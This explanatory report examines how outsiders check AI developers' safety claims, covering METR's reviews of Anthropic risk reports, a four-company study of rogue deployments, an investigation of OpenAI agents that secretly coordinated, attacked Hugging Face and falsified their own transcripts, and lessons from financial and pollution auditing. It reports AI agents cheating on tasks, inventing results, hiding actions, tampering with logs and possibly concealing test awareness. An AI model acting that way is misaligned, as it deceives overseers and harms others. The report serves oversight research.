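| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, any notable disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

If developers followed the standard, readers could spot several common faults for themselves. Stating the version clearly, for example, might have prevented some of the confusion about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The item on falsification is probably the most useful, because a developer that says in advance which score would change its mind will find it harder to explain that score away later, if there is a dated record of what it said.

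STREAM covers how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could give every detail of a written virology exam and still overestimate how much its model would help a beginner in a laboratory, as the 2025 biology trial showed. McCaslin and colleagues add that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test if the model, the questions or the software around the model is private.

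Some details should stay private because they could help someone make a weapon. The standard suggests that the developer show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. That is sensible, but the reader then depends on an assessor with special access instead of peer review. A reporting standard also can't reveal that a developer has left out an embarrassing result, so someone has to look at the company's records to find out.

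### When expert review worked quickly

In November 2026, outside experts took about two weeks to assess a difficult claim that an AI company had made about cryptography. A cryptographic standard comes with its own safety claim, that nobody with realistic resources can break it.

Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to study ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST chose to protect data against future quantum computers. Both depend on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November the company sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers. It published four papers on 30 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The proofs were machine-checked, meaning a computer program had verified every step.

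The main paper describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure, the kind these standards use. Its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, n, than cryptographers had thought possible. Leaving out constants, an exponential attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new attack takes roughly n to the power log n steps, which rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

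The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The attack's constants are so large that, by the group's calculation, breaking even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way, so the slower growth does not directly imply a weakness. CIRG expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue adopting the standards, at the highest security level they could support. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

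The claim was precise enough to check. A computer had verified the proofs, so the cryptographers could concentrate on whether the attack mattered in practice, without having to trust Anthropic or understand how its model had found the proofs. They also did not need access to the model. The standards were public, and many people had already spent years trying to break them.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, which was harder to check than the rest of the announcement. The value of that finding depends on how hard the company tried, just as the significance of a model's failure on a dangerous task depends on how hard testers tried to elicit the ability. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had withstood those attempts, and how much effort they had spent on each.

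An even quicker case had come in July, when Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new NIST standard for digital signatures, and posted it to NIST's public forum the same day. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

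Review was much harder when the evidence was secret. In the same week as NIST's statement, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other weaknesses in some of the cryptography already in use, and said these posed no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government would not identify the affected systems and that the experts who could explain were staying quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had found the weaknesses and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. Secrecy may well have been the right choice, because publication could have helped attackers. But the public had to take the agencies' reassurance on trust, even though many people in the field could have checked it.

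Most AI safety claims are more like the secret discoveries than the lattice papers. No one can calculate whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low," and no theorem connects a model's weights to that risk. AI has many capable critics, but they have had only a few years to develop their methods, and the systems they want to examine are mostly closed. Claims that a safeguard can fail are the closest to those in cryptography, because others can try a published jailbreak, at least until the developer changes the model.

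### Is criticism after publication enough?

One reply is that formal peer review no longer matters much. The cryptographers worked without waiting for a journal, and AI researchers post preprints and argue about them on forums and blogs within days. Much of the most useful criticism of safety claims has appeared this way, including Mowshowitz's objections to Anthropic's August report and Epoch AI's analysis of the Mythos Preview scores.

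This reply is mostly right about speed and skill. A volunteer who cares about a system card will probably read it more carefully than a graduate student with five papers to review and a deadline. Readers can also see the critic's name and reasoning. The conferences ICLR and NeurIPS have moved in this direction by publishing many of their reviews.

But public critics choose to read about the most famous models. A weaker developer's system card may get no serious attention even if that developer's safeguards are worse. Developers can also ignore a blog post, whereas authors who ignore their reviewers risk rejection. The criticism usually starts after the model is on sale.

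Critics also have to work from what the developer chose to publish. Mowshowitz could find a gap in Anthropic's reasoning because the company had published that reasoning, but nobody outside the company could have found the gap in its classifier just by reading what it published.

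## What happens when outsiders examine a developer's claim?

Since 2025, some developers have let outsiders see unpublished evidence. METR has had such access several times and describes its methods and terms in detail, so its reports are a good record of what private access adds. The developers gave METR access voluntarily and in most cases kept some control over what it could publish.

### Sixteen answers to one question

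METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May. Anthropic gave it the questions from the staff survey, an account of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the risk report, and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

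The survey form had a weakness that readers could not see in Anthropic's published summary. On the key question, whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, Anthropic could not have told whether they thought the chance was negligible or almost even. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

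Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three said the model could likely become such a replacement, and two thought this was already possible, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet counted the person among those who thought the model fell short. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after Anthropic had questioned them, and one gave no usable answer.

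Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. The five may well have misunderstood the question, but if it was confusing enough to mislead five of 16 people, some of the other 11 may have misread it too, in the opposite direction. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though it had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no particular reason to think the pressure was strong.

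The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the title and first line that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these flaws minor. It was more worried that staff might be poor judges of the matter, because its own randomised trials with programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

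Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in several sciences. METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

METR also objected that a model might be dangerous without fully automating research. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, AI could still progress enormously faster. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation and that the overall risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to establish that the risk was very low.

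### Evidence that arrived after the release

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. It had run its own tests of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic had also privately sent it examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. The public had been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

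METR (2026) had reasoned similarly about sabotage two months earlier. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

This is sensible reasoning about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but it does not justify the decision to release it, because Anthropic made that decision before the months of public use that METR found reassuring. The same reasoning would let a drug regulator approve a medicine because the people already taking it seemed well.

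Public use is fairly good evidence that a model cannot automate research in general, because many companies would profit from such an ability and some would probably talk about it. Public use is weaker evidence about research inside the developer, which could speed up without anyone outside noticing. METR's conclusion also did not extend to the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by the time the review came out.

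### What the developer changed

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports, both on the risk that a Claude model would sabotage the work of an organisation using it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Opus 4 and 4.1, and the March 2026 review covered Opus 4.6. In all three reviews, METR classed its objections as minor, significant or critical. It never raised a critical objection, which would have meant that it significantly disagreed with the main conclusion.

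| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sabotage by Opus 4 or 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| Private evidence | Unredacted drafts, sample test data, staff interviews | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review |
| Main objection | The model might reason harmfully without writing it down | The model might have recognised the alignment tests, and little evidence limited its abilities | The survey could not support "very low" |
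| Objections dropped after changes | Significant ones fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | 2 significant, 6 minor | 1 significant, 1 minor |

In October 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the argument did not cover simple thoughts, such as noticing that it is being tested, which a model might not need to write out. Anthropic also thought a model with bad intentions would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give more access to models that seem capable. METR disagreed, because such a model might prefer to hide its strength and wait for a better opportunity.

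METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of facts that its assessment depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. Readers could see METR's questions but had to trust its judgment that the answers were satisfactory.

Private answers sometimes made METR less worried. Before the March review, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for rewards that might teach a model to seek power. The company told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that its staff had checked those tasks and found nothing worse than in the rest. METR then downgraded one of its objections from significant to minor.

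In another case, Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on a test of whether it could complete a harmful side task unnoticed. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true ability was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about that result, but slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

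In its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checking procedures for the two models, but it thought such behaviour made it plausible that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed other problems.

The number of objections METR dropped is a poor measure of how much the evidence improved. In March, Anthropic sent back a revised report six days after it received METR's draft. Seven of the eight objections that METR then dropped concerned the reasoning, so Anthropic could fix those problems by rewriting its argument. For example, METR had asked Anthropic to specify, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objection about evaluation awareness, which required new experiments to address.

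METR also reviewed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought all five removals were reasonable, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information that was not really intellectual property. This kind of review is useful because readers of a redacted report cannot otherwise know whether the missing parts matter.

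Anthropic could veto publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews of its reports. It vetoed neither, and made METR rephrase only one minor point. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR published two versions of its review of the automated-research claim. One assessed the original report, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make the expected corrections. METR recommended the first, in which readers could see what had been wrong.

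### Four companies at once

The three reviews of Anthropic started from an argument the company had written, so Anthropic largely set the question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose its own question and asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission.

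Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. Each also shared private information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which private information METR could reveal, it wrote the public report.

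METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The public report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by inventing results or hiding what they had done, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

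Unlike Anthropic in the earlier reviews, the four companies had no right to approve the final text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits after they commented. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without any public announcement. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part, so the companies that stayed may give too favorable a picture.

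METR disclosed its other compromises. It marked a deletion in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to persuade four competitors to take part, but a regulator or a large customer would probably want to know which was the most careful.

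### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark would score them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

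OpenAI then invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The team had three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

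Shortly before, METR had set out what independent investigators of such an incident would need. OpenAI provided about half of it.

| What METR said investigators would need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not to the unreleased model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant ones, by the third visit |
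| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been prudent, since the model had just attacked another company, but it meant METR could not test whether the model would do the same again or go further under other conditions.

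#### Checking whether the evidence was complete

An investigator who relies on the company for documents may not receive all the relevant ones. METR found a good way to check for this on its second visit, when it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' exchanges, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It then searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each of the 15, and found the agent for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found it for six, and its larger version of the test suggested that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

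METR told OpenAI that it might be missing important events. OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. When METR repeated the test with 100 new messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the set, but could not trace the last one. One miss in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of the messages coming from agents outside the set, so METR could be reasonably sure it now had nearly all the agents involved, though some transcripts still had gaps.

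METR learned from the larger set, during its third visit, that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, a problem crash investigators seldom face with flight recorders. It found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. It found no sign of more ambitious tampering but could not rule it out, because successful tampering might leave no trace.

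#### Using AI to investigate AI

Three people could not read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

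METR did not catch Sol lying, but acknowledged that it might have missed a lie. Sol was an awkward choice because some copies of it had taken part in the attack. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, though it might have shared some of Sol's tendencies. METR judged that a careful person with enough time would have done the work better, but that nobody could have done it by hand in the time available.

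#### The terms

OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they cooperated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the benchmark had contributed. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would prevent another attack.

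OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR said that the public version left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admitted that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its decisions about wording and deletions.

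Critics objected, fairly, that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation whose limits it had largely set. After a crash, an airline does not decide which days the National Transportation Safety Board may examine. But OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, and it twice invited METR back to fill gaps that METR had pointed out. The investigation produced a detailed and fairly reliable account of what the agents did in one week, though it offers little help in judging whether something similar will happen again.

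### Outsiders with only the public evidence

Many outside reviewers never see private evidence. In September 2026, some used Anthropic's published documents to check its finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a new biological or chemical weapon. Like METR, they agreed with the conclusion but had doubts about the evidence.

The finding depended heavily on the opinions of a small group of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three of them had given feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with people on an RNA design task. It told the people to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, and it limited the model to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would have cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that a scientist's time costs $150 to $250 an hour, so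 two to three hours would cost between $300 and $750. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so this test may have understated what the model could do.

The reviewers lacked the private access they needed to settle this suspicion. With it, they could have asked Anthropic to rerun the test with ten million tokens, or read what the experts had written. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, but it reported no outside assessment of biological or chemical risk. Such a review is possible, since SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had already reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report with access to the private data behind the company's judgement. Anthropic had also answered SecureBio's follow-up questions.

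Private access would also have made the gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers easier to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models on platforms where the classifiers were not running. An outsider with access to the company's logs could have checked whether the classifiers had produced any results for that traffic.

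### How the reviews did on the six tests

METR was competent to judge arguments about AI research and software. It spotted the problem with the survey's lowest answer, and it devised a way to measure how many transcripts it was missing. It knew less about biology and cybersecurity, as it acknowledged, so a developer whose claim covers several fields would need more than one reviewer.

METR had much better access to information than an assessor who can only send prompts to a finished model. Nobody could have found the missing sixteenth answer without Anthropic's correspondence. But the developers still chose most of what METR saw, and METR usually had to trust that their answers were honest. A company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. The reviews therefore fall well short of the highest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, at which an auditor could rule out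 material deception by the company.

METR's methods were good at showing whether the evidence supported a claim, but less good at showing whether the claim was true, because METR had to rely partly on events after the release for that. In the August investigation, METR established what had happened in some detail but could not repeat the behaviour or trace its cause.

METR's independence is harder to judge. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and reported its own compromises, which a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. However, it agreed with the company's main conclusion in all three reviews of Anthropic's reports. It may have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen whether Anthropic would let it publish a rejection.

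METR's reviews were quick by the standards of aviation or medicine, but both came out after the model's release. METR took about four weeks for its sabotage review of Opus 4.6 and nine for its review of the automated-research claim. A review published after release can still improve the next risk report, and METR's work led Anthropic to correct its reasoning and its account of the survey.

No reviewer had authority to act. If METR had found in March that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, it could have told Anthropic and asked permission to tell the public, but it could not have taken the model off sale, required a better survey, or insisted on seeing the next model before customers did.

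## Can assessors be independent of the companies they assess?

Few assessors of AI can publish an unwelcome finding without risking something, because the companies they examine control things they need.

The most familiar threat to an assessor's independence is money. A company that chooses and pays its assessor can hire a different one after a bad report, and an assessor that wants more clients has a reason to become known as lenient. An assessor that refuses payment still needs access, which the developer can decline to renew. The developer may also have the right to veto or redact the report, as Anthropic and OpenAI had for some of METR's work. Staff move between assessors and developers, so an assessor may be judging former colleagues or a future employer. The company also often writes the criteria, so an assessor who is free to say whether a model has crossed a threshold may have no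 say in setting it.

None of this requires a bribe. An honest assessor who wants to be invited back may simply choose a softer word.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chose and paid.

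The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet auditors and people at the plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Taking the measurements properly cost much more, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

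The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
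- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings at these plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking too clean.

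| | Old rules | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

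Plants in the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

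The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues do have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the experiment's result may not apply to other industries.

### What could carry over to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working on these plants in the first year. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few organisations that can judge their hardest claims, so a random draw might well select an assessor that lacks the skills. But the new arrangement in Gujarat may have worked because plants could not dismiss their auditors, rather than because the auditors were assigned at random. An outside body could also prevent AI developers from dismissing their assessors, while still choosing those assessors for their competence.

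Payment from a central fund should be the easiest part to copy. Back-checks would work for any test that a second team can repeat. For example, a government institute could rerun a fifth of an assessor's hacking tests on the same version of the model, if the developer had kept that version and its safeguards unchanged. Judgements are harder to back-check, because two competent reviewers could read Anthropic's 16 survey answers and disagree without either being lenient.

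Paying assessors for accuracy requires a correct answer to check their judgments against. The colleges could measure particles in a chimney, but no one can measure whether the risk of a global catastrophe was "very low" last March. Paying assessors for agreeing with a second opinion would mostly teach them to predict that opinion.

AI assessors are also more vulnerable than the auditors in Gujarat were, because there are so few developers. An auditor who offended one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI assessor that offends one leading developer may lose access to a quarter of the companies it could assess, even if someone else pays for the assessment. Central payment would therefore help much less without a guarantee of access.

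### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. Its most famous failure, at the American energy company Enron, led to the creation of a body that inspects auditors. Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, stopped auditing public companies the following year.

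Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB inspects auditors' files and can fine or bar auditors. Its money comes mainly from compulsory fees on companies and brokers, so its budget does not depend on the approval of the audit firms.

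Companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any market that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

The PCAOB found that in about 39% of the audits it examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. That figure overstates the problem, because inspectors select riskier audits and thin evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, the auditors had signed all those opinions with apparent confidence, and without the inspections investors would not have known which firms had gathered too little evidence.

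An inspector can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees it had hired and one who still worked there. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits again to improve the inspection results. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, private firms called notified bodies certify many medical devices. Governments authorise these firms, but manufacturers choose and pay them. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave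 PIP time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

Unlike Enron, the PIP case can be explained without assuming that the assessor knew of the deception. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. It had examined the company's procedures and paperwork, and in 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that the law did not generally require it to make surprise visits or test the implants. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Competition may have discouraged closer checks, because a manufacturer that disliked surprise visits could switch to a less strict notified body.

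The EU's current rules require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. AI assessors could use something like a surprise visit. METR's random draw of agents' messages at OpenAI came close to one, because the company could not have known which messages METR would pick.

### Assessors that refuse developers' money

METR takes no payment for its independent assessments, so no developer can threaten to withhold fees, but it still depends on developers for private evidence and free use of their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and keeps such donations below half of its funding. Barnes added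 that high pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. Developers therefore affect the number of assessors even when they don't pay them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded, researches and promotes audits of frontier developers. It similarly accepts API credits from these companies but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists offers of credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and states that no donor provides a majority of the institute's money. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January, partly from current and former non-executive employees of AI developers.

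Those employees may want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage believes, but many of them probably own shares whose value a harsh audit could reduce. Other donors, by contrast, would benefit if audits became normal. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check, and Fathom campaigns for independent verification. AVERI publishes its donors' names, so readers can take these interests into account. It does not plan to audit developers itself, so its rules have not been tested in the hardest case, where an auditor has to report bad findings about a company whose help it will soon need again.

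### When the company rewrites the criteria

An assessor with no financial ties to a developer may still have to use that developer's definition of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, names the AI abilities that call for stronger protection, including helping people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic considerably reworded its definition of that ability between *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

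| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people make and use such a weapon | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| Point of comparison | None given | The same team without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and with only the AI models of 2023 |
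| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic made the change in version 3.3, on 26 May, and wrote in its change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". That aim is reasonable, because almost any good reference tool might "significantly help" an expert team, and the February wording gave no baseline for comparison. The new version gives an assessor more detail to judge against.

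Two days later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company presented the new wording in the card as a clarification, although its own change log called it a revision. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card, objects to the word "clarification" and calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross. The objection is fair, but the new threshold is not strictly harder to cross. A model now has to do more to cross it, but the weapon no longer has to threaten harm far beyond that of COVID-19. For example, a model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the July threshold but not the February one.

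*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* notes that Anthropic did not run new evaluations under the policy for this release because it judged Opus 4.8 no more advanced than Mythos. Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic discounted those results. The Next Web reported that the company's August risk report acknowledged that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. It is not certain that the models would have crossed the old threshold, which set a higher bar for harm, but a reader who remembered only the words "significantly help" would reasonably have expected a different verdict.

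Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a sensible main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now neglect other routes to a weapon. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. Outside reviewers can do little once a rule has been relaxed. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* applied the new threshold and agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below it.

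Crossing the line would have had limited consequences anyway. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The policy recommends much stronger security at this level for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to that alone.

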